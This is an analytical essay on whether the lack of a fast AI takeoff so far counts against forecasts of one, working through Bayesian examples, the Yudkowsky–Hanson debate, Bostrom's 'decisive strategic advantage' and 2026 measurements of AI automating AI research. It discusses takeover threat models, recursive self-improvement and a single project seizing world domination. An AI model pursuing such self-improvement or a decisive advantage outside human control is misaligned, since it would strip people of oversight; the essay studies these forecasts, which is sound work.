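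Christiano has used an imaginary dispute about the end of the world to illustrate how an event's failure to occur can be evidence. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. As time passes and the world does not end, Bob's view becomes less likely. Someone who gave them even odds at the start should give Bob one chance in three at the halfway point and about 9 per cent at time 0.9. Christiano was answering an expected objection that, on his way of counting, nothing that happens before a fast takeoff could ever support the people who predict one. He replied that this is unavoidable for a view like Bob's, which loses probability gradually while the world survives but would be vindicated all at once if the world ended at time 0.3, because Alice would then be wrong.

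### When a late trigger leaves the conditional untouched

Theory F combines a belief about when the trigger will come with a belief about what will follow it, and the calculations so far have kept the two together. Suppose someone holds them separately. She thinks an early trigger and a late one are equally likely, and the chance of no trigger by now was 0.1 on the early view and 0.8 on the late view. She also thinks a strong conditional, with a 0.8 chance of a lead once the trigger comes, is as likely as a weak one, with a 0.1 chance. If knowing when the trigger comes wouldn't change her view of which conditional is right, the two beliefs are independent, and each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25.

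After the wait, she multiplies each early combination by 0.1, giving 0.025, and each late one by 0.8, giving 0.2. Her confidence in an early trigger falls from 0.5 to 0.11. But the strong conditional still has half of the remaining probability, so her forecast of a lead stays at 0.45. The same evidence cut the forecast to 0.18 in the sharp case, where everyone who believed the strong conditional also expected an early trigger.

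Most real cases probably lie between these two. If 80 per cent of her confidence in the strong conditional is tied to an early trigger, and 80 per cent of her confidence in the weak one is tied to a late trigger, her forecast falls from 0.45 to 0.29. A critic who cites the wait as evidence against the forecast of a decisive lead therefore has to explain why beliefs about the trigger's timing should be linked to beliefs about the conditional.

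How long AI takes to develop and whether one team gains a lead may both depend on how many insights AI still needs. If a few are enough, somebody may find them soon, and a single team might hold them all. If AI needs thousands of small improvements, as Hanson argued about software tools, it will take longer and the improvements will accumulate in many places. A long wait would then be evidence that AI needs many improvements, and so evidence against a lead.

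The absence of the trigger can also be evidence about how strong the self-improvement loop would be. People already improve AI, and AI takes over that work when it can do it faster than they can. If AI were extremely good at improving itself, we might expect it to take over earlier, while it was still fairly weak at everything else. So the longer people remain in charge of the research, the less likely a very strong loop becomes. This argument is weaker if the loop starts only above some threshold. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile, a pile just below the critical size gives no sign of how violently a larger one would react, and when it reaches that size depends on the supply of bricks.

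A forecaster can also reach the two beliefs independently. She might get her date by extrapolating the price of computing power, and her view about leads from an argument about compounding returns. If the price stops falling, her date was wrong, but her argument about returns is unaffected. A listener who accepted the 0.8 on her authority still has some reason to trust it less, because he has learned that she can be badly wrong.

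### The dispute over whether anyone has learned anything

Scholl argued in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, that the years so far have taught people little about takeoff speed. Because recursive self-improvement "isn't possible yet", he saw little evidence either way about how fast it might scale. The exchange seems to date from late 2024, since another participant discusses OpenAI's model o1 as new.

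If beliefs about timing and speed are independent, Scholl is right, even about a theory whose dates have failed badly. In the calculation with four combinations, confidence in an early trigger fell from 0.5 to 0.11 while the forecast of a lead did not change. But Scholl was writing only about the speed of self-improvement once it starts, so his claim leaves open whether the wait counts against the wider theory that led people to expect a fast takeoff. If that theory also implied an early start, the wait counts against it, and also lowers confidence in the forecast of speed to the extent that beliefs about timing and speed depend on each other.

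The commenter Raemon agreed with Scholl that nobody has yet seen how sharp the self-improvement curve will be, but thought the world was already clearly different, strategically, from the one most people had been imagining in 2010. AI would have a significant presence in the world before self-improvement began, and Raemon thought it would be surprising if that made no difference. Scholl doubted that this contradicted anybody. As he remembered it, the argument for a fast takeoff was that self-improvement could be rapid with people mostly or entirely out of the loop, not that earlier systems would be useless. Raemon conceded that nobody had specifically ruled out AI-driven research before a fast takeoff, but thought Yudkowsky and others had at least implicitly imagined less of it.

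Raemon's reply concerns the widespread use of AI before the trigger, which is a separate observation from the trigger's absence and needs its own likelihood ratio. If that observation had a probability of 0.5 under F and 0.9 under G, the probability of F falls from 0.5 to 0.36 and the forecast probability of a lead falls to 0.35. If it had a probability of 0.9 under both, neither probability changes. Raemon's concession makes it hard to choose between these likelihoods, since nobody wrote one down in 2010. People who reconstruct one now already know how things turned out, and each side has a motive to remember the number that suits it. An unpublished mental picture is also weaker evidence of what a theory implied than a published sentence.

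Raemon also suggested that the first self-improving AI might arrive among several strong competitors and so fail to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This could lower the forecast without making the theory F less credible. Suppose that under F the chance of a lead is 0.8 when one project starts alone, but 0.4 when several start within months of each other. Someone who learns that several projects will start close together can keep her probability for F at 0.5, but she has to cut her forecast to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. But if the original forecaster did not think the number of competitors mattered, she cannot make this change without revising her theory.

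Scholl answered that "significant AI presence" is different from AI-driven research, and that little of the progress so far had come from AI-driven research. The commenter Logan Zoellner replied that much current AI research would be impossible without existing AI, mostly because researchers use models to generate training data for other models. Zoellner expected almost every part of the research to depend on AI in the same way. Raemon guessed that AI had sped up coding by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent before o1, and expected more meaningful AI-driven research within a year or so.

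This part of the exchange matters to the calculation because it puts N in doubt. If AI's share of the research grows gradually, people who disagree about how large a share counts as the trigger will also disagree about whether it has occurred. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is already real and does not lead to a fast takeoff. On that view, the trigger has occurred, and the evidence to weigh is that no project has gained a decisive lead since. If enough time has passed for a lead to appear, the ratio is 0.2/0.9 and F falls to 0.18. If the trigger occurred only last month, the absence of a lead is much weaker evidence, because under many versions of F no lead would have appeared yet.

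Christiano argued in 2022 that evidence can count against a prediction before it is settled. He was discussing the idea that a group of nine or ten people could build an AI that quickly took over the world. He wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that their results depended increasingly on scale and engineering and less on clever ideas. He granted that the prediction "isn't yet settled", but thought the trend was clearly against it.

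One of the developers of the LessWrong website disagreed, replying that small software teams often outperform very large ones and that OpenAI had perhaps thirty people when it released its language model GPT-2. Christiano thought fewer than ten had worked on the model, and pointed out that it was very far from taking over the world. About ten months later, another commenter counted roughly 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. The developer accepted this as counterevidence but noted that his view had also allowed for large teams making major contributions.

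Christiano's general point is sound, because Bayes' rule applies to evidence that arrives before a prediction is settled. How much large teams count against a decisive lead is less clear, since a large company could gain one too. Suppose someone gives G a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally between two versions of F, one in which a small group gains the lead and one in which a large company does. Suppose also that the growth of AI projects to hundreds of people had a probability of 0.2 under the small-group version and 0.9 under both the large-company version and G. After that growth is observed, the small-group version falls from 0.25 to 0.07, the large-company version rises from 0.25 to 0.31, and F as a whole falls from 0.50 to 0.38. The probability of a decisive lead falls from 0.45 to 0.37.

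The idea of nine people taking over the world could therefore lose much of its probability while the forecast of a decisive lead lost only a little. Christiano wrote that by 2022 people were mostly discussing whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion as it developed AI, which he considered a different kind of dispute. In the calculation, the large-company version remains plausible because it had a share of the probability from the start. Someone who adopted it only after the small-group version began to look unlikely should give it a much smaller share.

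## Whether the early forecasts were conditional as written

A forecaster can argue that the condition has not occurred only if the forecast included one. People who summarise the forecast today usually make it conditional, saying that once AI improves itself, one project will pull ahead of the others. But some of the original forecasts contain no "if" at all.

I. J. Good's 1965 paper contained both a conditional forecast and an unconditional one. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would then follow. He gave no date for this conditional forecast and did not qualify it with "probably". He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That unconditional forecast failed.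 The failure counts little against Good, since "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent, and it leaves his conditional forecast untriggered.

Good's trigger also differed from the one people now cite. He predicted that self-improvement would follow the creation of an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who points out that self-improvement has not begun is therefore saying that Good's predicted result has not occurred, and has to add that the machine has not been built either.

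### "At some point"

The forecast that people most often grade comes from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky opened a post on 1 December 2008 by writing that, at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

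The sentence has a hedge, "likely", but no "if" and no deadline. Because it has no condition, it can't be treated as a bet that is called off when the condition isn't met. No particular year can refute it, since a fast local increase could still come later. One such increase would prove it right, but it could be proved wrong only if AI development ended without one.

Hanson repeatedly added a date to Yudkowsky's claim, which had none. On 18 November he asked for the analysis that made Yudkowsky think hand-coded AI, which people program directly instead of copying from a brain, was likely in the next few decades. On 10 December he summarised the claim as saying that someone "soon may" find a design that lets a single AI take over the world. This summary added a date to the original with "soon" and weakened it by replacing "likely" with "may".

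Yudkowsky's own statements about timing were much looser. He rejected Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a way to forecast when AI would arrive, and the list of his positions that he posted on 11 December contains no arrival date. The closest thing to a deadline is an item in Hanson's list of points on which the two seemed to agree, which says that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, or by 2108. That item covers only its arrival, not a sudden jump. At a private debate in 2011, Yudkowsky still put the event at "some undetermined point in the future".

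Yudkowsky had a reason for staying vague. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part, and planners can estimate a new project from the record of similar ones. He thought that one could draw only loose conclusions about something without precedent, and admitted it had never occurred to him that his theory ought to produce numbers. He said that progress should speed up at a certain stage, but not by how much. That position is respectable, but it gives a grader in 2026 no date to check.

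### Self-improvement as one cause among several

The post of 1 December, "Recursive Self-Improvement", is mostly about an AI that rewrites its own algorithms, so a reader could reasonably take self-improvement to be the trigger. The next day, however, Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement was the biggest factor behind a hard takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor". On 9 December he described his main arguments as partly disjunctive, so that any one of the reasons alone could lead to a hard takeoff.

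Some of the other causes still depend on self-improvement. In his example of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, the AI was already improving itself, so in a sense the trigger would already have occurred, though progress was so slow that the planned changes would have taken fifty years.

Two of his causes don't need self-improvement. The first is that general intelligence might have a threshold, where adding one last component makes a system far more capable. He thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" this. The second is that computers ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with a hundred or so for a neuron. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, so the first program that thought well might think very quickly from the start.

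Evidence can count against a forecast of a fast local gain even if self-improvement has not begun. Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-improvement has a 40 per cent chance of producing such a gain, that a threshold and unused computer speed each have a 20 per cent chance, and that all three are independent. The chance of a gain from at least one of them is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 62 per cent. If AI passes the stage at which a threshold or unused speed should have produced a jump, and neither has, the chance falls to 40 per cent.

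Yudkowsky knew that a list of alternatives can sound weak. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that lawyers seldom tell a jury that the defendant killed for money or from jealousy or for revenge, although "or" makes the claim more probable. Listing alternatives also gives the evidence more ways to count against the claim. A forecaster who relies on several causes for a higher probability can't then excuse the whole forecast because one of them is absent.

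### A limit on ability instead of a date

On 3 December, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his analysis did and did not permit. He allowed that programmers might build an AI that could not really modify itself and push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely, and wrote that it would "count as a hit against me to some degree".

He then described two outcomes he did not expect. In the first, programmers push such an AI to the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat beyond any human, while it keeps improving smoothly and gains no insight into its own workings. In the second, a self-improving AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's scenario, in which many specialised AIs, none of which can do everything a human does, trade skills and improve together.

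A self-improving AI that stops improving can test Yudkowsky's forecast only after the trigger has occurred, but programmers could push an AI smoothly past human level without any self-improvement. If they did, Yudkowsky could not defend his forecast by saying that the trigger had not occurred, because he had said beforehand that it should have occurred by then. His forecast therefore has a deadline, set by a level of AI ability rather than a date.

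Placing a real system on that scale is difficult, because Yudkowsky pictured one mind whose general ability rises past a person's, whereas a real system might surpass every mathematician and still fail at tasks that an office worker finds easy. A defender of the forecast can call such a system less than human, and a critic can call it more than human. They would then be disagreeing about how to measure ability, and neither could still say that the forecast rules nothing out until self-improvement begins.

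### Did the condition come later?

Defenders of the forecast now rely heavily on its condition. Scholl, for example, argued that little evidence had arrived because recursive self-improvement was not yet possible. A critic can reply that the opening sentence of the 1 December text has no such condition. Yudkowsky also didn't add one in 2011, when he said that the case for expecting "a localized intelligence explosion" was very strong.

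The critic can also point to how Yudkowsky counted evidence in his favour. In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play Go better than any human, he argued that such rapid progress supported his side of the debate even without self-improvement. By the same reasoning, slow progress before the trigger has to count against the forecast.

The condition is in the 2008 posts, written long before anyone had a failed forecast to explain. On 18 November, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be indignant if better-designed minds, running a million times faster than human engineers, made slower progress than the engineers. This claim is about what would happen if such minds existed. In the 1 December post, he compared a new AI to a baby that would stall almost immediately if it had to improve itself. Programmers would have to improve it through ordinary research until its own improvements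 were large enough to lead to others.

Yudkowsky made the condition even clearer in his exchange with Hanson on 10 December. Hanson took him to be forecasting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He had in mind "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point", with the great increases coming afterwards. A day later he wrote that the vast increase comes when an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and that it would probably be fast "if it happens at all".

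These passages show that the condition was part of Yudkowsky's original forecast and was not added later to save it. He expected a period in which people do most of the work, so the lack of a runaway lead during that period does not by itself mean the forecast failed. But he made two forecasts, and only the first is conditional. He forecast a vast increase once AI can sustain its own improvement, and a defender can fairly call that forecast untriggered. He also forecast that a fast local increase is likely at some point, from one cause or another. This second forecast remains open, and evidence about any of the possible causes can raise or lower its probability.

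The meaning of "fast" changed during the debate. On 1 December it meant weeks or hours rather than years. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a takeoff of one week and would still hold for one of two years. He was measuring time in sequential computer operations. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ of these in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, so even a century seemed to him part of a narrow range. A takeoff of eighteen months would refute the forecast of weeks or hours but not the argument behind it, and a grader should record both results.

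Hanson pointed out that if the slower version took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of. A takeoff of a few days would have needed little secrecy, so by allowing for two years he made the lead depend on a further condition, that the project stay secret.

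### From the 2011 debate to Bostrom

Later versions put the condition nearer the beginning. Hanson recalled that the motion for the 2011 debate was that "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers in farming and industry did. Without an intelligence explosion there are no such first movers, so the motion is conditional even though it contains no "if". "Soon" means soon after the explosion starts, so the motion sets no deadline for the explosion.

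In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky named a slightly different trigger, "the first prototype intelligence that actually works". He expected this prototype to have a large advantage over biological brains from the beginning, partly because it could experiment on its own mental processes to find out which worked better. The trigger was a working general AI, and self-improvement would follow closely. His 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, stated Good's thesis more cautiously, saying that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again. As worded, this claims only that such a sequence is possible. The report argues about how much each round of improvement would yield, which matters only once machines are doing the research.

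Nick Bostrom stated the conditional most carefully, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He separated when machines will reach human level from how quickly they will go beyond it. Someone could think human-level AI was far off, or have no view about its date, and still expect progress beyond it to be very quick. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if and when it occurs, will probably be explosive. The takeoff he described starts at human-level AI, and at some point during it the AI takes over most of the work of improving itself.

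Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether the first project would gain one depended largely on how long the takeoff lasted. If it took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. Bostrom then asked separately whether a project with such an advantage would use it to take control.

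His reasoning matters for anyone who cites the closeness of today's rivals as evidence against a decisive lead. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week, the second laboratory is still nearly three months from starting when the first finishes, so the lead could be decisive. If takeoff lasts five years, the second starts when the first is only a twentieth of the way through. A three-month gap is therefore strong evidence against a decisive lead only for someone who already expects a slow takeoff. The gap might also change before takeoff begins.

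### Hanson's own conditions

In November 2008, Hanson wrote that trends suggested brain emulations, meaning working computer copies of particular human brains, would arrive in about two to six decades, or roughly 2028 to 2068. He also guessed that they would come before hand-coded AI. That guess could fail before 2068 if programmers reach human-level AI without emulating brains.

Hanson also forecast, based on the earlier shifts to farming and industry, that the next great change in economic growth would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month. This forecast is conditional on another such change happening, though Hanson thought that in a century the world would be substantially overdue for one. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the probability of failure between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky gave no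 comparable figure for his own conditional forecast in those exchanges.

Hanson gave figures for both himself and Yudkowsky on their central dispute, whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 per cent. Neither number is conditional. If Hanson had thought that hand-coded AI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving before emulations, and that a sudden takeover could happen only in that case, a total of 1 per cent would have implied a 5 per cent chance of takeover if it did arrive first. So his low number was partly a forecast about which technology would come first.

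In 2011 Hanson described a case in which he too would expect one team to get ahead. A brain emulation requires scanning, a model of how brain cells work, and enough computing power, and an emulation that is almost right does not work at all. If computing power was already cheap when the scanning and cell models were ready, the first team to succeed could quickly run a great many copies. Hanson thought this case relatively unlikely. He was less worried about scanning being the last piece, since he expected a large consortium to carry out the final scan. He was more worried about the cell models, because nobody could easily predict when they would be ready.

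Nobody has met that condition either, so the close race between AI laboratories in 2026 is no evidence of what would happen if somebody did. A critic who calls Yudkowsky's unmet condition an evasion has to call this one an evasion too.

| Forecast | Form | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Unconditional, dated | More probable than not |
| Good, 1965: an intelligence explosion after that machine | Conditional on the machine | None |
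| Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008: a fast local increase at some point | Unconditional, undated | Likely |
| Yudkowsky, 11 December 2008: a vast increase once AI can improve itself | Conditional on self-improvement | None |
| Yudkowsky, 2013: machines building ever smarter machines | Bare possibility | Could |
| Bostrom, 2014: an explosive takeoff | Conditional on human-level AI | Probably |
| Hanson, 2008: brain emulations in two to six decades, before hand-coded AI | Unconditional, dated | A guess from trends |
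| Hanson, 2008: an economy that doubles every week to month | Conditional on another change in growth | 50 to 75 per cent that the old pattern continues |
| Hanson, 2011: a lead for the first team to emulate a brain | Conditional on computing power already being cheap | A greater risk, in an unlikely case |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson put a date on his forecast about a sudden jump. A single jump would confirm Yudkowsky's "at some point" and count heavily against Hanson's "less than 1 per cent". Years without one can make Hanson's view more probable but can't confirm it, because a later jump would still count against it.

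## Whether AI-assisted AI research counts as the trigger

Yudkowsky's conditional forecast starts when an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably, but nobody in the 2008 debate said how to measure that. AI companies have since handed much of their own research to AI. Whether this counts as the trigger depends on the threshold, and people now use at least four:

1. The contribution threshold: AI contributes at all to building its successor. The test is whether code, data or any other output of one model goes into making the next.
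2. The majority threshold: AI does most of the work while people set the direction. The test is whether AI's share of the research passes half, on some stated measure.
3. The closed-loop threshold: AI builds its successor without people. The test is whether a company's researchers could stay away for a whole development cycle and come back to a better model.
4. The speed-up threshold: progress speeds up by more than added money and computing power explain. The test is to compare the pace before and after, and subtract what the extra spending would have bought anyway.

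AI could replace every human researcher without speeding up AI progress, if it worked no faster than they did. Progress could also speed up a great deal while people still run the laboratory.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about how AI research would be automated. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the figures below existed. Seventeen researchers described a gradual progression, which the paper divides into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers who still oversee everything, then handles parts of the research while people keep control of the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more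 sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

The interviewers defined automated AI research for participants as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to the most advanced models. They chose this over a stricter definition, which required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. The sample is small and far from random (25 of the 182 people invited), so it is a better guide to how researchers divide up the process than to how many hold each view.

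### When each round pays for the next

Economists ask whether each round of improvement speeds up research enough to make the next round come sooner. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the second doubling of software efficiency may take more research than the first. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before, and AI does all the research. Suppose also that doubling efficiency doubles the research done per month, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last.

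If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. An endless series of such doublings would fit into four years, so in practice some physical limit would end it. If k is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

Experiments make the condition harder to meet because they need chips. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, and the supply of chips is fixed, then doubling the labour multiplies the output by only √2, or about 1.41. Each round is then faster than the last only if k is below 1.41. With k at 1.5, a process that would speed up if research depended on labour alone would instead slow down, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

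Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model of this kind to estimate from the pace of progress how much AI must be helping researchers. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the algorithms. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of past progress and has not sped up, then doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Because labour is only half of the input to better algorithms, AI has to multiply labour by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra thinks, with a lot of uncertainty, that the multiplier may by now be about 10.

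In this model, AI's help has to keep growing just to keep progress at its new speed. If the pace doubled and then held steady, it would pass the speed-up threshold but would not show that each round of progress adds more than enough AI help to achieve the next at the same speed. That would require the pace to keep rising while spending and computing power grow no faster than before.

Using the economists' condition as the trigger also narrows the forecast. Compounding improvements were originally part of what was forecast to happen after self-improvement began. If compounding is the trigger, self-improvement that peters out can no longer count against the forecast, because by this definition it never began.

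### How much of the work AI does

Thickstun told the Associated Press that AI passed the contribution threshold years ago, citing programmers who use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic staff were copying short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors from about 2023.

The majority threshold is harder to judge because it depends on what a grader counts. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But by September, according to the Associated Press, Claude was leading only 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development, about half the share needed for a majority. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

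OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. The figure does not measure how much the agents get done. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

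In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, and that work gets no faster, faster coding soon stops helping. A commenter on Kwa's post noted that engineers who spend half their time on this other work could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise must therefore mean that the other work has sped up too, that engineers now do less of it per line, or that much of the new code is work nobody would have bothered to do before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

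Staff surveys are not much better. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a similar survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

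Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

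Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. It took 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that won 64 per cent of the time on the first kind of moment and 20 per cent on the second would beat researchers more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds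 of their decisions were of the first kind.

AI also showed weak judgement in METR's own tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Anthropic argues, against people who think judgement matters most, that ideas that change the whole field come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, it says, researchers who only have to choose them can direct far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect research to speed up with people still in charge, but it doesn't show that AI now improves itself without them, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Elon Musk said in March that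 his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence on the speed-up threshold comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. METR thought AI might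 account for about 80 per cent of it, but also reported that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact training task independently.

If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to 1.72, a little short of double. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

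The result was higher than some close observers had expected, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. He reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

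The doubling may simply reflect a training method that benefited Anthropic a year after it benefited OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving faster, by about the same factor, in mid-to-late 2024. The company was then introducing reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that speed-up to AI agents doing research, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

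Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated at about the time reasoning models arrived. So a new training method can apparently double the pace with little help from AI in the research. METR acknowledged that causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. It thought AI was mostly responsible for keeping up the pace since then, but its reasons are redacted.

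If a new training method explains the faster pace, the pace should rise once and then stay at the new level, which is what nostalgebraist sees after both jumps, though the data are sparse. If AI's help compounds, the pace should rise again. Cotra's simple extrapolation of compounding reaches superintelligence within a year of November 2026. Someone who believes in compounding should therefore expect Anthropic's pace to be well over twice the old pace by late 2027, and should become somewhat less confident in compounding if it is not.

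### The fall in pretraining loss

A sevenfold acceleration looks like much stronger evidence than a doubling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell seven times as fast after February 2026 as it had before. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting unseen text, before later stages of training teach it to reason and to act as an assistant. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

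The old rate was unusually slow, though. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training. The loss leaves out those stages, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

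If loss can stay flat while capability rises, it can also fall sharply without an equally sharp rise in capability. This seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about why two capability indices show no break in trend matching the break in loss. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output.

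In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for the loss data that doesn't require AI to have done any research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it couldn't use before. Two years of progress at the old rate would explain only 0.044 of the 0.117 fall in loss. But the old rate comes from the years when pretraining was stuck, so it probably understates what the researchers had learned, and larger training runs could explain the rest.

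Pachocki (2026) published the loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to track progress and set shared safety limits, not as a measure of AI's share of the research. The figures cannot distinguish gw's explanation from one in which AI did much of the work. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the text sample was small. METR's study of Anthropic has a much lower headline number, but it is better evidence on the speed-up threshold because METR tried to rule out computing power as the cause.

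### What each threshold does to the forecast

The threshold for the trigger affects how much confidence a theory loses when no decisive lead appears. The invented theories F and G put the chance of such a lead after the trigger at 0.8 and 0.1. For someone who starts with equal confidence in both, confidence in F falls from 0.5 to 0.18 if the trigger counts as met and the time allowed for a lead runs out without one.

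If only part of the time allowed has passed, her confidence in F falls less. Suppose both theories spread the chance of a lead evenly over that time. Halfway through, the chance of no lead so far is 0.6 under F and 0.95 under G, and her confidence in F is 0.39. The table allows either weeks, as in the original meaning of a fast takeoff, or two years, which Yudkowsky later said his core argument could accommodate.

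| Threshold | Observable test | State in December 2026 | F if a lead takes weeks | F if a lead takes up to two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Output of one model goes into the next | Passed by about 2023 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
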